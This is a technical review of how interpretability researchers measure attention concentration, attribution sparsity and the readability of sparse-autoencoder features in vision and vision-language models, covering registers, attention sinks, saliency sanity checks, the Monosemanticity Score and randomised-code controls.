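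Multimodal language models use the same attention mechanism for image and text tokens. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design. An image encoder such as CLIP's turns the image into vectors, a projector converts them to the same form as word tokens, and a language model processes instructions, image tokens and text as one sequence. Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Since the image comes before the question, every word of the question and the answer has its own attention map over the image.

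The weights in such a map do not sum to 1, because each word also attends to other text. Dividing them by their total makes the maps comparable but removes information about how much attention the image receives. A head that gives the image 1 per cent of its attention, nearly all on one patch, then looks as concentrated as a head that gives that patch 90 per cent.

### Measuring one head

The table gives the usual measures for three attention maps of 196 patches each. In the first, every patch has the same weight. In the second, one patch has 90 per cent of the weight and the other 195 share the rest equally. In the third, nearly all the weight is spread evenly over the 60 patches that a dog fills.

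| Measure | Uniform | 90% on one patch | Even over the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 7.61 | 1.23 | 5.91 |
| Effective number of patches | 196 | 2.3 | 60 |
| Hoyer | 0 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Share on the top patch | 0.5% | 90% | 1.7% |

In the second map, the favoured patch contributes only 0.14 bits of entropy. The other 1.09 bits come from the 195 patches that share a tenth of the weight.

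Researchers need to compute entropy for each head before averaging across heads. If two heads each put 90 per cent of their attention on a different patch, each has an entropy of 1.23 bits, but the average of their maps has an entropy of 2.12 bits and looks less concentrated than either.

Unlike these measures, mean attention distance depends on where the weight falls. For a patch i it is Σⱼ αᵢⱼdᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the distance in the image between patches i and j, and researchers average it over all patches i. Suppose a patch in one corner of a 224×224-pixel image puts 90 per cent of its attention on a single other patch. That attention adds 14 pixels to the corner patch's mean distance if the other patch is its neighbour, 16 pixels away, and 265 pixels if the other patch is in the opposite corner. The entropy is the same in both cases. The CLS token has no position, so this measure does not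 apply to it.

### Heads that outline objects

The best-known evidence that attention maps can be interpreted comes from DINO, a method Mathilde Caron and colleagues published in 2021 for training vision transformers without labels, including labels for where objects are. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) says that the last attention layer of a DINO model naturally focuses on coherent parts of the image, and that its maps are often interpretable.

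An object-finding program called LOST builds on these models. Its developers reported that it correctly located an object in 61.9 per cent of images in VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. This is indirect evidence about attention maps, because LOST compares patches by their keys, queries or values and does not use the attention weights.

A head that outlines an object also has only moderately concentrated attention. In the table above, the map that covers the dog is closer in entropy to uniform attention than to the map with a single peak. Ranking heads by entropy, Hoyer or Gini would put the single-peak map first, wherever the peak fell. The DINO maps are readable because they match the shapes of objects, which a sparsity score does not measure.

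### Background patches used as storage

Darcet and colleagues investigated why DINOv2 did badly with LOST. DINOv2's attention maps have isolated bright spots, often in plain background, and the patch tokens at these spots have output vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37 per cent of patch tokens had output vectors longer than 150, while most were shorter than 100. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had such outliers, which appeared about a third of the way through training. Darcet and colleagues found similar spots in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, a classifier trained on labels, but not in the original DINO.

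The outliers occur where a patch looks very similar to its four neighbours. To find out what the outliers contain, the team trained linear models to predict various things from a single token.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary patch | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
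| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

Outliers thus hold less information about their own patch and more about the image as a whole, although the gain on ImageNet is small. Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store global information. If so, an attention peak on such a patch gives no information about the wall or sky it shows.

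Their remedy was to train models with extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and LOST's success rate on VOC 2007 rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent with OpenCLIP. In OpenCLIP the artefacts appear in the keys and queries but not in the values, so, as described earlier, a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution.

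How common outliers are depends partly on how they are defined. Darcet and colleagues chose a cut-off by eye between two clearly separate groups of lengths. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2 per cent of tokens in each model as outliers. That rule finds outliers even in a model with no unusual tokens, so it matters whether the selected tokens behave differently from the rest. The study tests this by comparing similarity distributions for the two groups.

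### Moving the peaks

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outlier patches in one OpenCLIP model to a handful of neurons. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the outliers appeared after the sixth layer, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on them. Attention from the CLS token to these patches rose immediately afterwards. They then averaged each earlier neuron's activation over the outlier positions and picked the ten neurons with the highest averages, which they called register neurons.

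To test whether these neurons control the outliers, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and so did the peak in CLS attention. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

They also moved the outliers, which are the most prominent spots on the map, out of the image and into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. This needs no retraining. The model's accuracy on ImageNet, when it classifies images by comparing them with the class names, stayed at 71.3 per cent. When the team set the register neurons to zero instead of moving their activity, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. This suggests that the model needs the outliers but that they don't have to be on those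 patches.

Cleaner maps did not always match objects better. Jiang and colleagues split each CLS attention map into foreground and background and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines. With the extra token, OpenCLIP's overlap score (IoU) rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0 to 74.2 per cent. DINOv2's overlap score rose only slightly, from 38.3 to 38.9, and a version trained with registers scored 33.9.

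Register neurons are also a reason for caution about sparse units in general. Each responds almost only at a few positions, so it scores well on locality. Yet Jiang and colleagues argue that its role does not depend on the image and that correlating its activity with image features cannot reveal that role. A researcher looking for the concept behind such a neuron might settle on "plain background" and miss what the neuron does.

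### Image tokens that every word attends to

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in multimodal language models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention from words such as "knife" and "cup" went to the relevant objects, but also to the same few irrelevant image tokens for every word. Language models are known to put heavy attention on tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, such as the marker that opens a text. The irrelevant image tokens had extreme values in the same two internal dimensions of the language model as the opening marker did.

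To detect sinks, Kang and colleagues divide a token's value in each sink dimension by the root mean square of all its values, and count the token as a sink if the larger result is at least 20. In one collection of photographs, 90.5 per cent of image sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9 per cent of all image tokens. In a second collection, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 per cent. Sinks were therefore only slightly more likely than image tokens in general to lie in the background.

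The team then blocked all attention from text to the image sinks and tested the model on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in a picture. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially. The team also measured how much each image token added to the text tokens, using the length of its weighted value vector after the head's output matrix. The sinks added less than other image tokens did.

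The comparison with random tokens is imperfect, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The random tokens change from layer to layer, while the sinks mostly persist, so random blocking affects many more tokens but leaves each of them readable in other layers. Blocking also puts the model into states that never occurred in training. Softmax then redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens, so if a sink held 90 per cent of a head's attention, blocking it makes every other weight ten times as large.

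A second experiment suggests that sinks serve some purpose even if their content is not useful. Kang and colleagues moved 60 per cent of the weight on sinks, including those in the text, to the other image tokens. When they did this in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. When they did it only in selected heads, accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8 to 85.9 per cent. One explanation is that many heads have nothing to add for most words, but their weights must still sum to 1, so the excess goes to a sink.

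The heads were selected by the share of their image attention that falls on tokens other than sinks. A head with 0.60 of its attention on the image, including 0.54 on sinks, scores 0.10. Blocking image attention in high-scoring heads reduced the model's performance more than blocking it in random heads. Low-scoring heads had sparse, scattered maps, so selecting by sparsity alone could easily have picked the wrong heads.

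It is unclear whether these sinks and the outliers in image encoders are the same. Kang and colleagues think the language model acquired the mechanism during its training on text. Jiang and colleagues studied the encoder of another LLaVA model and report that its outliers carry over into the language model's attention. When they moved the outliers to an extra token, the attention maps became cleaner and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Both accounts could be right if the language model tends to use the encoder's outliers as its sinks, but neither study tests this.

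### Sparsity as a score for heatmaps

Attribution maps are heatmaps that try to measure directly how much each pixel contributed to an output. They do not depend on attention, but researchers often judge them by how concentrated they are. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measures this concentration with the Gini index of the absolute attributions. It mainly uses integrated gradients, which averages the output's sensitivity to each pixel over small steps from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

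In adversarial training, a model learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average Gini index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Penalising large weights with an L1 term raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. On handwritten digits, the index rose by 0.06 with adversarial training and by 0.004 with the L1 penalty.

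For networks with one layer, Chalasani and colleagues show mathematically that adversarial training pushes the weights of weakly predictive features towards zero, which makes the attributions sparser too, so a sparser map reflects a real change in the model. For deep networks they have only measurements, which don't show whether people understand the sparser maps better. The raw score also depends on the images. Most of a handwritten-digit image is black, and a pixel that equals the baseline gets no attribution, so even an ordinary model's maps score high. They therefore report improvements instead of raw scores.

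*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) instead uses the entropy of the absolute attributions, which it calls the explanation's complexity. Complexity is lowest, at 0, when the map marks a single feature.

A program that always marks the top-left pixel, regardless of the model or image, produces explanations with an entropy of 0 and, for a 224×224-pixel image, a Gini index of 0.99998, the maximum. It also perfectly satisfies another of Bhatt and colleagues' criteria, low sensitivity, which requires similar images to have similar explanations. Only a test of their third criterion, faithfulness, can show that these explanations are unrelated to the model.

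Faithfulness is the correlation between the attribution of a set of features and the change in output when those features are set to a baseline value. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ and ignores x₄, and all four inputs equal 1. Setting the inputs to a baseline of zero one at a time lowers the output by 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Attribution map | Entropy (bits) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 1.46 | 1.00 |
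| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.77 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.77 |

The last two maps have the same perfect entropy, but one marks the most important input and the other marks the input the model does not use. The accurate map has the worst entropy of the three. Bhatt and colleagues accept this trade-off because an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too difficult for a person to understand.

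The problem gets worse when sparsity becomes a training target. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds the Gini index of a model's average attributions to the training objective and notes that this term is optimal when one feature has all the attribution. Only the prediction loss counteracts this.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, cautions that entropy is easy to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. It also describes effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. This measure ties sparsity to the model's output, so the corner pixel could not satisfy it. Both kinds of score remain in use. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents as images and text, includes effective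 complexity, entropy and the share of features above a threshold.

### Heatmaps from randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that the corner pixel is a practical concern. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed its heatmaps at each step. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change as that learning is erased.

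Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Because the maps hardly changed, their sparsity scores could hardly have changed either, so a good score would not be evidence of what the network had learned. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* recounts a 2015 argument for preferring Guided Backpropagation to plain gradients because its maps look cleaner.

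Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero when signs were included. Adebayo and colleagues warn that visual inspection can miss such a change. The Gini and entropy scores described above can miss it too, because both begin by taking absolute values.

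Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. Its images contained more than one object, and separate models were trained to name different ones, so a good map had to highlight the object its model used. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these tasks, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but noted that the randomisation technique can affect results.

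Researchers still use the test for new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heatmaps of its patch-based classifier change greatly when the weights are random. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a program that marked a different random pixel for each set of weights would also pass and get a perfect sparsity score.

### Removing the attended region

Concentrated attention is informative when removing the attended region changes the output more than removing a similar region elsewhere. The result can depend on how the region is removed. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy, but moving their activity to an extra token did not, so the drop came from the lost storage rather than from the image content of the background patches with the outliers. To test whether a region's content matters, a researcher should therefore change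 its pixels and leave the model itself unchanged.

The replacement pixels can affect the result too, since a black square is a visible object. A region can fail the test even though it matters if another part of the image carries the same information, just as removing one of two redundant units has no effect.

Jiang and colleagues tested CLIP on images of an object with a misleading word written over it, and CLIP chose the word over the object in 50.5 per cent of them. When they replaced the area of the text with its average colour, the figure fell to 7.6 per cent. When they left the pixels alone and moved the outliers onto the text, which erases the local information in those patches, it fell to 7.5 per cent. The two methods had nearly the same effect, which is good evidence that the written word was causing the mistakes. The team located the text with character-recognition software and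 did not rely on how concentrated the model's attention was.

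## Does learning a sparse code give readable features?

To test sparsity fairly, a researcher has to learn several codes for the same layer of one network and vary only their sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) did this for CLIP. In sparser codes, the images that activated a typical latent were more alike. Other studies also find that learned features are easier to read than single units, but not all of them varied sparsity.

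### The Monosemanticity Score

If a latent has one meaning, the images that activate it should resemble one another. The Monosemanticity Score (MS) measures this resemblance over a large set of images.

Pach and colleagues first pass every image through a second image model, usually DINOv2, and take the cosine similarity sₙₘ between the resulting vectors for images n and m. Using a second model means that CLIP does not grade its own features. They then rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each pair of images gets a weight, the product of its two rescaled activations ãₙ and ãₘ, which is large only if both images activate the latent strongly. The score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of different images:

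MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ.

Suppose a latent has activations of 8 and 6 on two photographs of koalas, 2 on a photograph of a ruler and 0 on one of a phone. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph, the score is (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.1) / (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.19), or about 0.6. Without the response to the ruler, the score would be 0.9.

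The published formula divides by the summed weights, while the preprint by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs. Under the preprint's formula, a latent that fires on 50 of 50,000 images could never score above about one millionth, so only the published formula can produce the scores reported in both versions.

CLIP's original neurons all score about 0.01, probably because this is the average similarity of all pairs of images. These neurons take both negative and positive values, so a typical response falls near the middle of the rescaled range and almost every pair gets some weight. A neuron could therefore have very similar top images and still score 0.01. Part of the gap between latents and neurons comes from how the score weights units that are rarely inactive, and the score's dependence on firing rate needs a separate control. The scale also depends on the model used to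 measure image similarity. When a smaller CLIP replaces DINOv2, the original neurons score 0.48 and the latents average about 0.6.

### Which set of images looks more alike?

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed online workers two grids, each containing the 16 images that most strongly activate one unit. The workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". In total, 71 people judged 1,000 pairs of units, and a majority vote of three answers decided each pair. Some units were original CLIP neurons and others were latents of SAEs trained on CLIP or SigLIP.

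The majority picked the unit with the higher MS in 82.8 per cent of cases. Agreement was 56.6 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The main text of the preprint gives 79.0, 55.7 and 93.5 per cent, but the table in its appendix fits the published figures.)

The overall figure gives equal weight to small and large differences in score, although large ones are unusual. In one of the study's SAEs, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random latents typically differ by about 0.2. For differences of 0.1 to 0.3, people agreed with the score 66 to 71 per cent of the time. MS can reliably distinguish a latent that responds to koalas from one that responds to a jumble of unrelated images, but it is much less reliable for ranking ordinary latents.

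The workers' task was also easier than understanding a feature. A grid of 16 koala close-ups looks uniform even if nobody can tell whether the latent responds to the animal, the grey fur or the framing. Unlike participants in the forced-choice and clicking studies, the workers never had to predict how a feature would respond to a new image. They also saw only the strongest responses, whereas MS includes weaker ones.

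A score based on comparing whole images favours narrow concepts over broad ones. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things sorted by species. The mean score rose from 0.06 in the first of the SAE's five nested groups, where general features tend to be, to 0.24 in the last. A latent for "bird" could be clear to a person and still score lower than a latent for one species of owl.

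### Fewer active latents per image

For the main test of sparsity, Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs of the same width on the last layer of the same CLIP network, with different values of K, the average number of latents that may be active per image. The table gives each SAE's scores and the share of the layer's variance it reconstructs.

| K | Mean MS | Highest MS | Variance explained |
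|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 74.9% |
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |

These SAEs are almost certainly exactly as wide as the layer, with 768 latents, although Pach and colleagues describe them in the appendix as 16 times as wide. The row for K = 20 matches the results they report elsewhere for an SAE with 768 latents.

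Lowering K from 50 to 1 raised the mean score fivefold but cut the explained variance by more than half. With K = 1, an SAE can do little more than sort images into groups, one per latent. Each latent then fires on about 60 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, close to the 50 in each class, so some similarity among those images is to be expected. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise.

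Since K changes both the score and the reconstruction, a fairer comparison holds the reconstruction roughly constant. In their results, an SAE with 768 latents and K = 50 explains 74.9 per cent of the variance and has a mean MS of 0.07, while an SAE with 3,072 latents and K = 20 explains 74.1 per cent and has a mean MS of 0.23. The second SAE scores about three times as high with fewer active latents per image, although it also has four times as many latents in total.

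Width alone can't explain the improvement over the original neurons. With 768 latents, the same number as the layer has neurons, about 90 per cent of the latents still scored higher than the neurons did. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the latents are non-negative and the neurons are not, which affects the rescaling step. Training could also give the latents new directions.

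### The best latent and the typical latent

The paper's main table gives only the score of each SAE's top latent. The appendix gives the scores of typical latents, which leave a different impression. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, all with K = 20.

| Number of latents | 768 | 1,536 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 | 49,152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest MS | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
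| Mean MS | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Lowest MS | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Variance explained | 66.8% | 71.6% | 74.1% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

The highest score would tend to rise with width even if the latents got no better, because the highest of 49,152 scores is usually above the highest of 768. The lowest score falls for the same reason. A score of 1.00 also requires images with nearly identical DINOv2 embeddings, so that latent may fire on only a few near-duplicate photographs.

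The mean score is highest at 3,072 latents and then falls. Over the whole range, the share of latents active on an image drops from 2.6 to about 0.05 per cent, so a smaller active share does not guarantee a higher mean score. Pach and colleagues note that the number of latents above any given score still grows with width. This helps someone looking for a few clear features, but someone reading the whole code will also find many more unclear ones.

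The gap between the highest and mean scores is largest in the middle of the network. After layer 11, the widest Matryoshka SAE has a highest score of 1.00 but a mean of 0.03, barely above the mean for the original neurons. Latents there may respond to textures or shapes shared by photographs that are otherwise different, which a comparison of whole images would miss.

Duplicate latents do not explain the good scores. In an SAE with 12,288 latents, only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs of latents shared any of their top 16 images. Pach and colleagues also steered LLaVA's descriptions with single latents, but that tests a latent's influence rather than its readability.

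### Extra pressure with the same number of active latents

The reconstruction loss of a TopK autoencoder depends only on the k largest values, so a latent can fall just below them on thousands of unrelated images without increasing the loss. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds two alternative penalties that apply before the k largest values are selected. Suppose the encoder gives 5, 4, 3.9 and 3.8 for an image, and k = 2. The first penalty is proportional to the sum of the discarded values, 7.7, and pushes them towards zero. The second is proportional to the L1/L2 ratio of all four values, which the Hoyer measure also uses, and pushes activity towards fewer latents.

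They applied the penalties to SAEs with 8,192 latents for CLIP, for SigLIP2 (a successor to SigLIP) and for a vision transformer trained on labelled images. In each comparison they held the network, the data, the width and k constant, and averaged over three random starts. With k fixed, the penalties made activity sparser only before the cut, and the number of active latents stayed the same. The table shows mean MS on ImageNet.

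| Network | k | No penalty | Penalty on discarded values | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.561 |
| Supervised transformer | 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| Supervised transformer | 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 |

Reconstruction stayed about the same or improved slightly, whereas it worsened when Pach and colleagues raised scores by lowering K. The gains range from large for the supervised transformer to negligible for SigLIP2. In the column without a penalty, a smaller k goes with a higher score for all three networks, which matches the earlier result on other networks. But lowering k from 128 to 32 more than doubled the supervised transformer's score, while it raised SigLIP2's by less than 5 per cent.

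Fewer responses per latent cannot directly explain the gains, because with k = 32 the average latent fires on about 195 of 50,000 images with or without a penalty. A penalty can still make some latents fire less often and others more often, which could affect the average score.

Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise MS without worsening reconstruction, so the increase in MS is partly a result of that selection. Class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, is better evidence because it was not used to choose the strengths. At k = 32, the penalty on discarded values raised mean purity from 22.0 to 27.8 per cent for CLIP and from 24.4 to 38.4 per cent for the supervised transformer.

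The ratio penalty changed the pattern of activity far more than the other penalty did, but it raised MS and purity less. If concentrated activity made latents readable, the ratio penalty should have raised both more. It mainly helped a linear classifier recognise an image's class from fewer latents.

Which values a penalty covers also matters. Both penalties apply only to latents that are selected for at least one image in the current batch. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this restriction in one run on CLIP, the first penalty left 2,514 latents dead instead of 40. Penalising the selected values as well as the discarded ones sharply worsened reconstruction and lowered the peak MS.

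These results are limited evidence of readability because Jacquier and colleagues computed MS with the same network whose activity the SAE encodes. A latent therefore scores higher when it groups images that the network represents similarly, whether or not people would find them similar. The researchers also ran no test with human participants, though they looked through examples themselves.

### Human tests of neurons and dictionary elements

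Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 of them completed the study successfully. Participants did the forced-choice task with either single neurons or elements of a learned dictionary. Each experiment covered 80 neurons from across the layers of ResNet50 or VGG16 and paired each neuron with one dictionary element.

To find a neuron's partner, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, the method to which Hoyer added sparseness constraints, to express the whole layer's activity on those images as sums of ten non-negative patterns. As the partner, they chose the pattern that was most often the strongest across the images.

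| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, usual contrasting images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched contrasting images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched contrasting images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues tried to keep participants from answering by just ruling out the wrong image. They took the contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones, or from the nearest related categories. The gap for ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. They say the control only partly removed this shortcut.

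The dictionary elements were also about as important to the networks' decisions as the neurons. Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the output was to each element and neuron, and found no significant difference in ResNet50 and a small advantage for the dictionary elements in VGG16. So the patterns that people found easier to recognise were not ones that the networks ignore.

This is good evidence that learned directions can be easier to recognise than single neurons, but we can learn little from it about sparsity. Non-negative factorisation tends to produce sparse codes, but Colin and colleagues did not set a level of sparsity or compare several. They did not use an SAE, and their dictionaries had ten elements, whereas an SAE usually has thousands. They also compared each neuron with a pattern picked from ten candidates. They picked the pattern by frequency, not clarity, but one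 shared by many of the 300 images may well be easier to see.

One result from Colin and colleagues goes against a simple link between sparsity and interpretability. They used the Hoyer measure to assess how much each dictionary element depends on just a few neurons. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's elements were spread over more neurons. People still did better with ResNet50's elements, scoring 85.1 per cent against 81.5 per cent for VGG16's. With single neurons, they scored about the same on both networks. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, which would make its neurons a poor guide to what the network represents. Because they compared only two networks, other differences between the two could also be responsible.

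### Clusters in image networks and in the visual cortex

The simplest sparse code assigns each image to exactly one group. In 2023, Klindt and colleagues made such a code by K-means clustering in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the clusters with single neurons. The clusters' top images were more alike than the neurons', even with 256 of each.

They also trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer, varying sparsity directly through the L1 penalty and the number of latents. The autoencoders' directions scored better than neurons but worse than the clusters. Their best average was −0.0188, against −0.0159 for the clusters, in arbitrary units where higher is better. The clusters' higher score fits the high MS that Pach and colleagues found at K = 1. Both results favour codes that place an image in a single group, and both rely on a score that is higher when the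 images in a group are similar.

Klindt and colleagues scored these directions with LPIPS, the older measure of image similarity, instead of human judgments. They restricted the analysis to an early layer because LPIPS matched human choices best there. They also report that more interpretable features are active in a smaller region of a map that places similar images close together. This link is close to circular because they used LPIPS both to build the map and to score interpretability. A unit whose top images are alike by LPIPS will score well, and those images will also tend to be close together on the map.

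The same clustering gave similar results in recordings from brains. One dataset covered 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects, and their responses to 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. Some clusters corresponded to faces, others to round objects or keyboard keys. An automated version of the forced-choice task was easier with clusters than with single sites. Clusters also did better for 159 neurons in a face area and for brain scans of people looking at photographs. In the scans, clusters matched more closely across people and sessions than single points in the brain did.

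Klindt and colleagues did not vary sparsity in the brain data, and noise is another possible explanation. Combining many recordings into a cluster averages out some of their errors, so the result is more repeatable even if no neuron mixes concepts.

Clusters also had an advantage over neurons in image networks with untrained weights. Groups of similar images can therefore come from the photographs and the network's architecture, without any training.

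## Can the usual scores tell a meaningful sparse code from a random one?

If an untrained network can yield groups of similar images, an untrained sparse autoencoder may do so too. An SAE with 1,024 latents and random weights that keeps the 32 largest values for each image produces a code exactly as sparse as that of a trained SAE of the same design. In both, the average latent fires on 3 per cent of images. Each untrained latent responds to a random direction in the network's space. CLIP already places similar photographs close together, so the images furthest along a random direction tend to have something in common.

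This makes the untrained SAE a useful control. If a score is as high for the untrained SAE as for a trained one, it isn't measuring anything the SAE learned. Adebayo and colleagues used the same reasoning when they randomised a network's weights and checked whether its heatmaps changed. A cruder control replaces the code with random activations unrelated to the image.

### Matching latents to labels

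Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran both controls on several published scores and on two of their own. By their own scores, a latent is interpretable if it corresponds to something people have labelled. The labels came from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 latents and encoded one vector per image from CLIP or DINOv2.

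The matching score depends only on whether a latent's activation is above zero, not on how strongly it fires. Suppose six of ten photographs show a bird with a striped belly. Latent A fires on all six and on two others, latent B fires on four of the six, and latent C fires on the other two striped-belly photographs. The F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, is 0.86 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.50 for C. A search for the single best latent therefore picks A.

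But B and C together would describe the attribute perfectly. To find such groups, Klotz and colleagues use a greedy procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. Their preferred version picks latents by a variant of the F1-score that gives precision more weight, on which B scores 0.91 and A scores 0.79. After picking B, the procedure removes the four photographs that B covers and picks the latent that best matches the other two, which is C. The attribute counts as present whenever B or C fires, and the F1-score for the pair is 1. The procedure stops when another latent would not raise the F1-score or when it reaches a set limit, usually three latents. The final score is the average F1 over all attributes.

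Crossing off the photographs matters because the latents that individually match an attribute best often cover the same images. For one Matryoshka SAE on COCO, the ten best individual latents per object scored 0.08 together, while the greedy procedure, also limited to ten, scored 0.34.

A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so some will match a label by chance. This is why the matching score of an untrained SAE rose steadily with the number of latents. When Klotz and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

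### Editing one attribute

A latent can match a label by responding to something that usually appears with the labelled object. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the top four images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball. The latent may well have responded to tennis in general.

To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator, Flux2, to make pairs of pictures that should differ in only one respect. They either changed one attribute of a bird, such as making a solid breast spotted, or removed all objects of one kind from a scene. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

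They then check whether the matched latents respond. When a solid breast becomes spotted, the pair earns 1 point if the latents for "spotted" start firing and another if the latents for "solid" stop firing. It loses a point for a change in the wrong direction. The average over all pairs is the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. Its maximum is 2 for birds but 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things.

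The edits were not perfect. People checked every pair of scenes that Klotz and colleagues kept, but only some of the pairs of birds, and a blind check of previously unchecked bird pairs rejected about one in ten. Groups of latents matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone still switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low. The figure for birds seems fairly high for an edit to a single attribute, although flips in opposite directions cancel out in TAPAScore.

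### Trained, untrained and random codes

With CLIP, TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations, and the matching score also clearly dropped. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all latents, barely differed among the three conditions on either collection.

Two other published scores were also unreliable for telling trained codes from random ones. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor to relate latents to labels, separated the two on COCO but not on CUB. CKNNA, which measures how well a code preserves which images are neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections tend to keep nearby points close together, so an untrained encoder can do well on this score.

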